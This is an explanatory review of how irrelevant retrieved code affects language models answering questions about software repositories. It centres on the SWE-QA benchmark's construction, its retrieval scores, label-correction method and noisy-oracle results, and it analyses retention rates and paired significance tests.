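# Irrelevant retrieved code as a test of code question answering: do models keep the correct answer?

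## Code question answering, retrieval and irrelevant context

Code question answering is the task of answering ordinary-language questions about source code, from a single function to a whole repository (the collection of files that makes up a software project). *RepoProbe* (2026), a benchmark for questions about whole repositories, defines the task as a = f(R, q), where a system f takes a repository R and a question q and returns a written answer a. The answer might explain how a feature behaves, why its developers designed it that way, or what a configuration setting does. Unlike bug fixing, the task leaves the repository unchanged, so there is no altered program for a tester to run.

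*Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan et al., 2026) cites an estimate that professional developers spend about 58% of their time trying to understand existing code. Many now ask a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to answer their questions about it. The model usually works from code that a search tool has retrieved from the repository, and some of that code is irrelevant to the answer.

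A noisy-oracle test measures how much irrelevant code harms a model's answers. The tester gives the model all the code a question needs, adds irrelevant code that a real search tool ranked highly, and checks whether correct answers stay correct. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) ran such a test in *SWE-QA*, using multiple-choice questions about Python projects.

### How a search tool chooses code

A model can draw on what it learned in training or on its context window, the text it receives along with the question. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026) explain that training is a poor source here because repositories change quickly, which makes a model's knowledge of them outdated, and because models recall specific facts less reliably than they read them from the prompt. But the context window is limited, and a large repository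 can have hundreds of thousands of lines. Even when the whole repository fits, Alebachew and colleagues point to earlier work in which including all of it lowered accuracy. A system therefore has to select which code to include, and the usual procedure has four steps.

1. The tool cuts every file into chunks, short pieces that may each hold a function or a class.
2. An embedding model, a neural network trained for this purpose, turns each chunk into a vector (a long list of numbers). Chunks with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The tool stores these vectors in an index.
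3. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector as well. The tool compares that vector with each stored one and ranks the chunks by similarity. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a chunk's vector c, which is (q · c) / (|q| |c|).
4. The tool puts the k highest-ranked chunks into the prompt together with the question, where k is a number that the designer sets.

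Commercial products work this way. GitLab's *Codebase Semantic Indexing* describes the same cutting and embedding, and Microsoft describes a version of Copilot Chat that runs this kind of search when a prompt seems to need more of the project. According to GitHub, the advantage of vectors is that they find relevant code even when the exact words do not match. BM25, an older method, ranks chunks by the words they share with the question (*Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language*, 2026). Some newer assistants skip the index and let the model look through the files itself.

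The ranking measures resemblance, and code can resemble a question without answering it. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues note that a large repository contains many pieces of code with similar wording, so one question can match many of them. The tool also returns a fixed number of chunks, k. If a question needs two chunks and k is ten, at least eight of the returned chunks are irrelevant, however good the tool is.

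### An invented example

In this invented example, an accounting program imports invoices from a spreadsheet and reads dates with a function called `parse_date`. A developer asks, "What happens when we import an invoice whose due date is 31 February?" The search tool returns five chunks, ranked below.

| Rank | File | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `legacy/dates.py` | An old function, also named `parse_date`, that returns today's date if it cannot read the text | Distractor |
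| 2 | `core/dates.py` | The current `parse_date`, which raises an error on an impossible date, or returns an empty value if the caller passes `strict=False` | Gold (definition) |
| 3 | `tests/test_dates.py` | A test that calls `parse_date("31/02/2026")` and expects an error | Distractor |
| 4 | `docs/dates.md` | A documentation page: the web form shows a warning when a user types an impossible date | Distractor |
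| 5 | `billing/import.py` | The import code, which calls `parse_date(due, strict=False)` and saves the result | Gold (call) |

Gold chunks are the ones needed for the correct answer, and all others are distractor chunks. The correct answer is that the program saves the invoice with an empty due date. This answer requires both gold chunks because the definition allows two behaviours and only the call shows which one the import uses.

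Each distractor suggests a different wrong answer. A model that reads the old function in place of the current one will answer that the invoice gets today's date. A model that relies on the test might answer that the import stops with an error, which is what `parse_date` does unless the caller passes `strict=False`. A model that relies on the documentation page might conclude that the user sees a warning, which is true of the web form but not of the import. Each chunk is accurate but answers a neighbouring question, which is also why a search tool would rank it highly.

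The labels in the table are less reliable than they look. Two functions in this example share a name, and a line at the top of `billing/import.py` determines which one the import uses. If the tool cut the file just below that line, the gold chunk would omit it, and the only remaining clue in the prompt would be the word "legacy" in a file path. A tester would then record a wrong answer as distraction, even though the incomplete gold chunk was partly to blame.

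### Three settings and what they measure

A model can be given the same question with three different contexts. In the oracle setting, it gets only the gold chunks, which here are the definition and the call. In the noisy-oracle setting, it gets all the gold chunks plus distractors, which here means all five rows of the table. In the pipeline setting, it gets whatever the search tool returned. With k = 3, that is the old function, the definition and the test, but not the call.

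Two figures describe how well the search went:

- recall@k = gold chunks among the top k / all gold chunks
- precision@k = gold chunks among the top k / k

In the example, recall@3 is 1/2 and precision@3 is 1/3. Raising k to 5 increases recall to 1 and precision to 2/5, but also retrieves the documentation page. Testers average these figures over many questions.

Two more describe what the distractors do to the answers:

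- distraction loss = accuracy(oracle) − accuracy(noisy-oracle)
- retention rate = questions answered correctly in both settings / questions answered correctly in the oracle setting

These can come apart. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly in the oracle setting. With distractors added it keeps 69 of those and gets 6 of the other 25 right. Accuracy is 75% both times and the distraction loss is zero, yet the retention rate is 92%. In general, with r for the retention rate and g for the share of previously wrong answers that turn right,

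distraction loss = (1 − r) × accuracy(oracle) − g × (1 − accuracy(oracle)).

A small distraction loss can therefore hide many answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The distractors don't cause all of these changes, because a model that guesses or varies from run to run will change some answers even if the prompt stays the same. A second oracle run is the obvious way to measure how many.

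What a user experiences is the pipeline setting, and its shortfall against the oracle splits in two:

accuracy(oracle) − accuracy(pipeline) = [accuracy(oracle) − accuracy(noisy-oracle)] + [accuracy(noisy-oracle) − accuracy(pipeline)]

The first bracket is the distraction loss. The second bracket, the remainder, comes mainly from missing gold code, because the noisy-oracle prompt always contains all of the gold code and the pipeline prompt often lacks some of it. The two prompts may also differ in the number and order of their chunks, which could contribute to the remainder. The equation is plain arithmetic and holds for any test, but how the total divides between the brackets has to be measured.

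The clearest recent measurement of how irrelevant context affects answers comes from PDF documents, not code. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models either the gold pages alone or the top three pages from a search tool, and separated questions where the search found every gold page from those where it missed at least one. Compared with the gold pages alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost only 1.9 to 4.2 percentage points when the search found every gold page, and 35 to 39 when it missed one or more. For GPT-5.4, missed pages explained 5.1 points of an 8.0-point gap. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost 25.9 and 19.9 points even with every gold page in the prompt, and in 87% of these errors the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. The loss from distraction evidently depends a lot on the model, so a figure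 for one model is weak evidence about another.

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, found the same spread with questions from theoretical science. They gave 14 models the relevant documents, first alone and then mixed with others on related topics. Average accuracy fell from 62.9% to 51.2%, a distraction loss of 11.7 points, though the individual results ran from a 19.3-point loss for Qwen3-Max to a 1.2-point gain for Gemini 3 Flash. Some caution is in order, since they shortened over-long text by removing its middle. If that cost the mixed prompts some relevant material, part of the 11.7 points is really missing evidence. (They also report a "retrieval loss", which involves no search tool. It is the gap between handing a model the key concepts directly and giving it the mixed documents.)

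Agents that run many searches in a row also fail mostly because they don't find the evidence they need. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) sorts wrong answers by whether the agent had found any gold evidence. For five of the six agents, most wrong answers came from runs in which the agent had found none.

### Kinds of irrelevant text

A random distractor is a chunk that the tester picks without regard to the question, such as the accounting program's code for drawing charts. A hard negative closely resembles what the question asks for, as all three distractors in the example do. The term "hard negative" comes from the training of search tools, where, as *The Distracting Effect* (2025) explains, it means an irrelevant passage that looks relevant to the search tool. Such a passage does not necessarily mislead the model that writes the answer.

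Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MUDDLE* with 270 questions about long documents. They added two or four other documents to each source document, either hard negatives or random documents of about the same length, so that length could not explain a difference. GPT-5 mini scored 76.3% with the source alone, 76.7% with two random documents added and 73.7% with two hard negatives added. With four added documents, it scored 74.8% when they were random and 70.7% when they were hard negatives. The gap between random documents and hard negatives is small but statistically significant when the results for two and four documents are pooled. The other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, did worse with hard negatives than with random documents at one of the two sizes and better at the other.

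Irrelevant context that resembles the question can even help the model answer it. In an example from *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a model must complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "The capital of France is Paris" in front raised the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.8, presumably because it demonstrates the pattern. Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the score by 1.1. This is only one illustrative prompt, but it gives us a reason not to assume that the most similar text always does the most harm.

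Contradictory text differs from irrelevant text because it asserts a competing answer to the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" or an outdated documentation page that says the import rejects impossible dates when the code no longer does. It is not clear that a model should ignore such text. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, argue that an ideal model keeps its answer when someone adds a distractor, but changes it when the supplied text conflicts with what the model learned in training. A retention rate would count that change as a failure. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) labels both passages that contradict the answer and passages that are merely irrelevant as "distracting".

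An attacker plants text to produce a particular wrong answer or action, and can rewrite the text until it works. A search tool selects chunks for their similarity to the question, regardless of whether they mislead the model, so a model that handles similar but irrelevant chunks well may still be easy to attack. Noisy-oracle tests of code question answering use only random distractors and hard negatives.

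The method goes back to tests of reading comprehension. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, took questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled an answer but didn't contradict the real one. One system correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, then switched to "Jeff Dean" after they added a sentence about a Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. This is close to a worst case, because for each question they used whichever of up to five sentences lowered the score most. They also separated the correct answers that systems kept from those they changed, an early form of the retention rate. After training on such sentences, one system scored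 70.4% on them, but only 39.2% when they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the fake answers. Jia and Liang concluded that it had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence.

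## How SWE-QA builds its noisy-oracle test

Elkoussy and Perez presented SWE-QA in May 2026 at LREC, a conference on language resources. It has 9,072 multiple-choice questions about 12 Python projects, including the web framework Django, the plotting library matplotlib and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. All 12 come from SWE-bench, an older benchmark in which models try to fix problems reported in these projects. *SWE-QA: Can Language Models Answer Repository-level Code Questions?* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an unrelated benchmark with the same name. It has 720 questions that call for written answers, and experienced developers checked each one.

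### From source files to questions

Elkoussy and Perez first split every source file into non-overlapping chunks of up to 1,000 characters. Where possible, their program cuts at blank lines and at the start of a class or function, so a short function usually stays whole. A function longer than 1,000 characters spans two or more chunks.

SWE-QA then used Python's parser to turn each file into a syntax tree, which represents how the parts of a program fit together. It extracted from the tree the entities the code declares, such as classes, functions and variables, and the functions and methods the code calls. Linking both to the chunks made it possible to look up which chunk defines a function and which chunks use it.

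They modelled their questions on the work of Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), who in *HOTPOTQA* collected questions about Wikipedia that require facts from two articles. SWE-QA has two types:

- A declaration-and-call question has two gold chunks, one that defines an entity and one that uses it. There are 4,584 of these.
- An interacting-entity question has three gold chunks, which define two entities and show them working together. There are 4,488 of these.

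No project could contribute more than 600 questions of either type, which kept the largest projects from dominating.

A small language model from Meta, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote all the text in four steps:

1. It received the gold chunks and wrote a question about them.
2. It wrote a detailed answer, then shortened it.
3. It wrote three wrong options of the kind that a well-meaning but mistaken student might choose.
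4. It rewrote the correct answer in the style of the wrong options, so that a model could not pick it out by its length or tone.

People reviewed a sample of the prompts' output before Elkoussy and Perez ran the prompts on the full dataset, but nobody reviewed every question.

Some questions may not need all of their gold chunks. The published prompt for questions about a single entity specifies one short question about, for example, the entity's purpose, behaviour or possible improvements, but does not require the answer to depend on both the definition and the call. Elkoussy and Perez report that they checked for this dependence in a later step, but do not report how many questions failed.

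HotpotQA gives some reason for doubt, even though its human question writers were explicitly told to make both articles necessary. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) gave graduate students 200 of those questions with one of the two gold paragraphs missing. The students still scored 82.06 F1, compared with 87.37 for others who had both. If many SWE-QA questions also don't need one of their gold chunks, their oracle prompts already contain irrelevant code.

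### A question about matplotlib

Elkoussy and Perez illustrate the benchmark with a question about `Scaled`, a matplotlib class that describes the size of one part of a figure. A model has to combine information from two files to answer it.

The first file defines the class. In Debian's *axes_size.py*, a copy of that file, `Scaled` has a method called `get_size` that returns two numbers, a relative size and an absolute size. For `Scaled(1.)` the relative size is 1 and the absolute size is 0. The second file, which matplotlib publishes as the example *Axes with a fixed physical size*, uses the class to lay out a figure 6 inches wide:

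`h = [Size.Fixed(1.0), Size.Scaled(1.), Size.Fixed(.2)]`

The first and third items are padding, and the middle one is the plot. The answer depends on how an absolute size of zero affects this layout. The plot takes whatever width the padding leaves, but a model that looked only at the class might conclude that the plot has no width.

The calculation itself is in a third file. Debian's *axes_divider.py* contains a class called `Divider`, which finds a factor k such that all the relative sizes, multiplied by k, plus all the absolute sizes add up to the total width. In the example,

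k = (6 − 1.0 − 0.2) / 1 = 4.8

and the plot is therefore 1 × 4.8 + 0 = 4.8 inches wide. A model can make a good guess at this from the two gold files, because a comment in the example identifies the padding. But they don't contain the rule, and a guess could easily go wrong on a slightly different question. Changing `Scaled(1.)` to `Scaled(2.)`, for instance, would not make this plot any wider, because k would fall to 2.4.

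The example also shows that a gold chunk can itself contain distracting code. The definition of `Scaled` is only about 350 characters long, so a chunk of up to 1,000 characters probably includes a neighbouring class. The class just above it, `Fixed`, returns a relative size of 0 and puts the given size in the absolute part. A model that confused the two classes would get the layout backwards, even in the oracle setting.

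### The three evaluations

In the oracle evaluation, each of 15 models received the gold chunks, the question and four options, and had to reply with a single letter. Random guessing would score 25%.

The second evaluation tested a search tool, and no model answered questions. Elkoussy and Perez indexed all the chunks of each project with SFR-Embedding-Code-400M_R, the smallest of three embedding models that Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024) trained for *CodeXEmbed* to search both code and text. For each question they retrieved the ten highest-ranked chunks and checked how many were gold.

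For the noisy-oracle evaluation, Elkoussy and Perez added the highest-ranked non-gold chunks to the gold chunks as distractors. They ran this test on only the three models that performed best in the oracle setting.

The table below shows the search results. The hit rate is the share of questions for which the search found at least one gold chunk. NDCG is a ranking score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for gold chunks near the top. The last row is precision multiplied by the number of chunks.

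| | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Recall | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Hit rate | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| NDCG | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Gold chunks found per question | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

The top ten chunks include about one gold chunk, which leaves roughly nine available as distractors. For the 27% of questions where the search found no gold chunk, all ten are available.

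The table also shows that this search tool's top ten results lacked some of the gold code a model needed for at least 77% of the questions. The top ten contained 0.96 gold chunks per question on average. They included at least one for 73% of the questions, which accounts for 0.73 of that average and leaves 0.23 for second and third chunks. So at most 23% of the questions can have had two or more gold chunks in the top ten, and every question has at least two by definition.

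Elkoussy and Perez describe this retrieval as sufficient for later tasks, but they did not test whether models could answer from it, so SWE-QA has no accuracy figure for retrieval and answering combined. It can measure how much accuracy models lose to irrelevant code, but not how much they lose when the gold code is missing. These search scores suggest the second loss could be much larger.

Some of the difficulty comes from the wording of the questions. Liu and colleagues report that the same embedding model averaged an NDCG@10 of 61.89 out of 100 across ten other code-search datasets. It scored the equivalent of 40 on SWE-QA. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was given the gold chunks when it wrote each question, and it sometimes wrote as if the reader had them too. One of the printed examples mentions "the provided code", and another concerns classes named B, C, D, E and F. These phrases give a search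 tool little to match, whereas a developer searching a project would be more likely to name the feature or file they wanted.

### Distractors from a single search tool

Distractors from real search results have a clear advantage over randomly chosen chunks because they are mistakes a search tool actually makes, and they resemble the question in wording or subject. However, they reflect the mistakes of only one tool. BM25, which matches exact words, would have returned different irrelevant chunks, and a larger embedding model might have too.

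A better search tool might make the test harder. *The Distracting Effect* reports that irrelevant passages from stronger search tools mislead models more than those from weaker ones, and that high-ranked irrelevant passages tend to mislead more than low-ranked ones. If the same is true of code, SWE-QA makes its test harder by using the highest-ranked distractors and easier by using a small embedding model. The largest model in the same family averages 70.46 on the ten datasets, so the irrelevant code it retrieves might be more misleading. However, *The Distracting Effect* used ordinary text, and SWE-QA tried only one embedding model.

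The way distractors are chosen can greatly affect a model's score. Min and colleagues kept HotpotQA's questions and gold paragraphs and replaced only the distractors. The original distractors were the eight paragraphs whose wording best matched the question. For the new set, they took the 50 best matches and kept the eight that their own model rated most likely to contain the answer. That model's score fell from 67.08 to 46.84 F1, then rose to 60.10 after they retrained it on distractors chosen in the same way. This is a severe test because they chose the paragraphs to fool that same model, but it shows that a score "with distractors" means little without knowing how the tester chose them.

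Elkoussy and Perez do not say in their paper how many distractors they added or in what order the chunks appear in the prompt. Their project page, *SWE-QA Project Teaser* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), mentions only "additional distractor chunks". By comparison, Yang and colleagues specify that HotpotQA mixes eight distractors with two gold paragraphs in shuffled order. Elkoussy and Perez have released the oracle and noisy-oracle versions as separate datasets, so anyone who downloads the noisy-oracle version can count the chunks for each question.

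The missing details affect what the test measures. If Elkoussy and Perez used every irrelevant chunk in the top ten, a typical prompt had about nine distractors and two or three gold chunks. If they used only those in the top three, it had about two distractors, often fewer than the number of gold chunks. Chunk order also matters, because if the gold chunks always came first, a model that relied mostly on the beginning of the prompt would look robust but would do worse with the chunks shuffled.

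Even the larger version would be short. Ten chunks contain at most 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read) at a typical four characters per token. Two or three gold chunks add at most 3,000 characters. Current models can read many times that amount, so the test measures whether they can tell relevant code from similar code and reveals little about how they handle very long prompts.

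### Useful code labelled as irrelevant

SWE-QA treats a chunk as gold if Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used it to write the question. Every other chunk counts as irrelevant, and no one checked whether that was true. The matplotlib question shows how this can fail. The `Divider` code contains the rule that determines the plot's width, and the developers' comment at the top of `axes_size.py` directs readers to it. But it is in neither of the two gold files. If the search tool ranked it highly, it would enter the noisy-oracle prompt as a distractor, although it is probably the most helpful chunk in the project for anyone who has already read the other two. (The published example does not include the search results, so the tool may not have retrieved it for this question.)

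This probably happens in more ordinary ways too. A widely used function may be called in dozens of places, and the question writer saw only one. Many of the other calls would support the same answer equally well, as would tests of the function's behaviour and documentation pages about it. A search tool is likely to find these chunks because they concern the same function.

Useful chunks among the distractors make the distraction loss look smaller, because each wrong answer they correct offsets a correct answer that other distractors turned wrong. The retention rate doesn't count these corrections, but it can also be too high, since a useful chunk may help a model keep a correct answer that the other distractors would have changed.

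Checking the labels by hand would be slow, because someone would have to understand each question and read all of its distractors. A faster check would be to give a model the distractors without the gold chunks. If the model did clearly better than with no code, some of the "irrelevant" chunks must contain useful information. Elkoussy and Perez do not report this test.

### Wrong answer labels

The answer labels have problems too, because Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the small model that wrote the questions, also decided which answers were correct. When Elkoussy and Perez later tested it on its own questions in the oracle setting, it chose the labelled answer only 66% of the time. That is a reason to check the labels, though the ones it didn't choose aren't necessarily wrong, since small models are inconsistent and the wrong options were meant to be tempting.

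Elkoussy and Perez corrected labels by comparing the models' answers in the oracle setting. They excluded the three weakest models to keep poor guesses out of the vote, which left 12. They flagged a label if fewer than three models had chosen the labelled answer and at least 11 of the 12 agreed on a different one. This identified 66 questions, or 0.7% of the total. They checked ten of these by hand, found the models' answer correct in all ten, and changed all 66 labels.

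Most of the changes were probably right, though ten is a small sample. If 15 of the 66 changes had been mistakes, a random sample of ten would still have missed all of them about 6% of the time. The 12 votes were also not fully independent, because three came from gpt-oss-20b at different reasoning settings, and two each came from variants of Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-Mini.

A greater concern is the number of wrong labels that remain. The rule finds an error only when almost every model gives the same correct answer. For nearly half of the questions, at least 10 of the 15 models chose the labelled answer. If questions with wrong labels are about as difficult as the rest, the rule would have found fewer than half of the wrong labels, and there were probably well over 130 to begin with. The rule also cannot repair a question for which all four options are wrong.

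These errors should affect the distraction loss less than they affect accuracy, because the oracle and noisy-oracle versions share the same labels. However, the correction introduces a slight bias. The models' agreement in the oracle setting determined the new labels for the 66 corrected questions, so nearly all the models count as correct on them in that setting. Adding distractors could therefore lower their scores on these questions but hardly raise them. This bias can change the distraction loss by at most 0.7 points, and probably by far less, but some of the losses are only about a point.

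### Questions built from a syntax tree

Elkoussy and Perez point out that using a syntax tree to find questions biases SWE-QA. The tree records what is visible in a program's text, such as definitions, calls and class inheritance, but misses behaviour that appears only when the program runs. In Python, for example, a program can choose which method to call while it is running, or wrap one function in another that changes its behaviour. SWE-QA therefore has few questions about such code, although it is often the hardest kind to follow.

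The bias would also favour some systems over others. Many code editors have a command that jumps from a call to its definition, using the same kind of information that Elkoussy and Perez used to pair the gold chunks. An assistant with that command could find both chunks of a declaration-and-call question almost directly. Elkoussy and Perez warn that comparing it with an assistant that lacks the command may not show a real difference in understanding.

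No model used such tools in the noisy-oracle test, but the way the questions were built may have helped models there too. Both gold chunks for a declaration-and-call question contain the name of the entity it asks about. If the question gives that name, a model can discard every chunk that lacks it without understanding any of the code. A model can't use this shortcut on the invented accounting question about an invoice due on 31 February. That question never mentions `parse_date`, and three of the retrieved chunks that do mention it disagree about what happens to an impossible date.

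## What SWE-QA's noisy-oracle results show

With only the gold code in the prompt, the 15 models that Elkoussy and Perez tested scored between 19.94% and 74.41%. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters, scored highest. Google's gemma-3-4b-it (72.00%) and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct (70.05%) came next, with only about 4 billion parameters each. All three did better on declaration-and-call questions, which have two gold chunks, than on interacting-entity questions, which have three.

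Some of the other scores are a poor guide to how capable the models are in general. SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, the smallest model, scored five points below random guessing. That gap is too large to be chance on 9,072 questions, so the model probably often failed to reply with a usable letter. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 60.98%, about five points less than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the small model that wrote the questions and their answers. This is possibly because Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct tends to choose the answers in its own key even where the key is wrong or debatable.

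### Accuracy with distractors added

The table below gives the accuracies Elkoussy and Perez report for these three models with and without distractors. The changes are the differences between the two accuracies, and the last column gives them as numbers of questions.

| Model | Questions | Oracle (%) | Noisy-oracle (%) | Change in points | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | All | 74.41 | 74.31 | −0.10 | −9 |
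| | Declaration-and-call | 78.75 | 77.94 | −0.81 | −37 |
| | Interacting-entity | 69.98 | 70.61 | +0.63 | +28 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | All | 72.00 | 70.63 | −1.37 | −124 |
| | Declaration-and-call | 75.32 | 73.97 | −1.35 | −62 |
| | Interacting-entity | 68.60 | 67.22 | −1.38 | −62 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | All | 70.05 | 68.79 | −1.26 | −114 |
| | Declaration-and-call | 74.58 | 73.01 | −1.57 | −72 |
| | Interacting-entity | 65.41 | 64.48 | −0.93 | −42 |

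The paper contains three errors about these changes:

- Elkoussy and Perez give Llama's overall drop as 0.04 points in their discussion and 0.1 in their table. The two accuracies differ by 0.10.
- They write that Qwen had the largest decline, but Gemma's was larger. Qwen did have the largest drop on declaration-and-call questions, which may be what they meant.
- They print a drop of 1.55 points for Gemma on declaration-and-call questions. Subtraction gives 1.35, and only 1.35 fits Gemma's overall drop of 1.37. A drop of 1.55 would have made the overall figure about 1.47.

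None of this changes the main result, which is that the distraction losses were between 0.1 and 1.4 points.

The bias from the 66 corrected labels matters more for Llama than for the other two models. If distractors changed a model's answer on 10% of those questions, the model would lose six or seven correct answers. That is a small part of Gemma's net loss of 124 questions but most of Llama's net loss of nine. Rescoring both settings without the 66 questions would remove this bias.

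### How many answers stayed correct

Llama's accuracy barely moved, but this doesn't establish that it kept its correct answers. Let b be the number of questions that went from right to wrong when Elkoussy and Perez added distractors, and c the number that went from wrong to right. In the oracle setting Llama had 6,751 right answers and 2,321 wrong ones, so

b − c = 9 and retention rate = 1 − b / 6,751.

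The retention rate is highest when b, the number of answers that went from right to wrong, is as small as possible. Llama had a net loss of 37 correct answers on declaration-and-call questions, so b must be at least 37, although the overall totals alone would allow 9. It could be exactly 37 if no answers to interacting-entity questions went from right to wrong. The upper bound on the retention rate is therefore 1 − 37/6,751, or 99.5%.

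The retention rate is lowest when c is as large as possible, which would be 2,321 if every wrong answer turned right. Then b would be 2,330, and the lower bound is 1 − 2,330/6,751, or 65.5%. The same calculation gives a range of 59.2% to 98.1% for Gemma and 55.5% to 98.2% for Qwen.

The lower bounds are unrealistic, since distractors would have to correct every mistake a model made. However, research on compressed models, which store their parameters less precisely to save memory, shows that many answers can change while accuracy stays about the same. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) described answers changing from right to wrong and from wrong to right between a model and its compressed version. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons of this kind from public records. In the median comparison, accuracy changed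 by 2.2 points, while 12% of the questions went from right to wrong or the reverse. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical accuracy, the two models still differed on which questions they got right.

If 10% of SWE-QA's questions changed in this way, about 907 in all, Llama's net loss of nine would consist of 458 answers that turned wrong and 449 that turned right. Llama's retention rate would be 93.2%, Gemma's 92.1% and Qwen's 92.0%. The three models would be nearly equal at keeping correct answers, even though their distraction losses differ by a factor of more than ten.

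Some answers would change even without distractors. Ning and Li (2026) measured this variation in *Same Agent, Different Answers*. Their system answered 400 general-knowledge questions by searching a small collection of web documents and then a larger one, with two runs on each. Answers disagreed in meaning in 21.1% of pairs from different collections and 10.9% of pairs from the same collection. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves about 10 points of disagreement due to the larger collection, even though accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) makes the same subtraction in its tests of how the way a question is presented affects the answer.

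Elkoussy and Perez report only one oracle result per model in SWE-QA, so even a reader who had every individual answer could not separate the effect of the distractors from ordinary variation between runs. A second oracle run would serve as a control by showing how often a model keeps its correct answers when no distractors are added. The effect of the distractors could then be estimated as the drop from that rate to the noisy-oracle retention rate.

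Any such figure also needs a clear denominator. The 458 answers that turned wrong were 6.8% of Llama's originally correct answers but 5.0% of all its answers. *Labels, Sources and Routes* reports the second kind of rate. The "no-degradation rate" in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures how often a model does at least as well with retrieved documents as without them, so a question the model gets wrong both times counts as a success.

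### Testing the losses against chance

Because each model answered the same questions in both settings, the right comparison is a paired one. The standard method is McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 and which Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted to language models. The test ignores every question that a model got right both times or wrong both times. If distractors neither helped nor harmed on average, each remaining question would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. For b + c tosses, the difference b − c has a standard deviation of √(b + c), so the test statistic is

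z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

Elkoussy and Perez don't report b + c, so its value has to be assumed. Kübler and colleagues take 10% as typical for compressed models, which is close to Singh's median. In SWE-QA, 10% is 907 questions, which gives a standard error of √907, or about 30 questions (0.33 percentage points). Under this assumption, Gemma's loss of 124 questions is 4.1 standard errors and Qwen's loss of 114 is 3.8, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for either. Llama's loss of nine is 0.3 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about three times in four.

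These conclusions don't depend on the 10% figure. Gemma's loss would stay beyond the 1.96 threshold unless more than 44% of the questions had changed, and Qwen's unless more than 37% had. Llama's loss could not reach the threshold, because at least 65 questions must have changed (37 of one type and 28 of the other), and even that minimum would give a z of only 1.1.

Pairing matters here because treating the two settings as if they used separate sets of questions would double the standard error to about 0.67 points. Gemma's loss would then only just pass the threshold, and Qwen's would fall short of it.

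Llama's result is about what rerunning the same test could produce. When Kübler and colleagues reran a smaller Llama model with the same command, 1.3% of its scores changed, but its accuracy moved by only 0.02 points. On SWE-QA, 1.3% would be about 119 questions, and a typical net change would be around 11. The variation may be greater, since Elkoussy and Perez ran most models at their default settings, which often include some deliberate randomness.

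Llama's changes on the two question types are also too small to support much of a conclusion. It gained 28 interacting-entity questions, where Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the extra code may have helped it rule out wrong options, and lost 37 declaration-and-call questions. If 10% of answers changed, the gain is 1.3 standard errors and the loss is 1.7, both below the threshold.

A result that chance could explain isn't proof that distractors had no effect. Singh points out that a claim of equal accuracy needs its own test, with a margin that the tester sets in advance. The tester then checks whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference falls entirely inside that margin. For Llama, again with 10% of questions changed, the interval runs from a loss of 0.65 points to a gain of 0.45. That would be enough to support a claim of equality within one point, but not within half a point. Singh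 also gives the number of questions such a test needs if the true difference is zero:

n = (2.49 × √p / m)²

Here p is the share of questions that change, m is the margin, and 2.49 gives the test an 80% chance of succeeding. With p = 0.10, SWE-QA has enough questions for a margin of one point, which needs about 6,200, but not for half a point, which needs about 24,700.

The standard errors above are probably somewhat too small. McNemar's test treats questions as independent, but many SWE-QA questions come from the same project, and some may share chunks. If one misleading chunk appeared in the prompts for 20 questions about the same class, those results would carry less information than results from 20 unrelated questions. Gemma's and Qwen's losses are far enough from the threshold to remain significant after a moderate correction.

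Repeated runs would make the comparison more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes noise caused by a model's varying answers to the same question from noise caused by the choice of questions. In paired comparisons, the noise from varying answers is usually larger, and averaging over several runs reduces it. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 11 points to 8, and that pairing and averaging together lower it to between 2 and 4.

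### Model size

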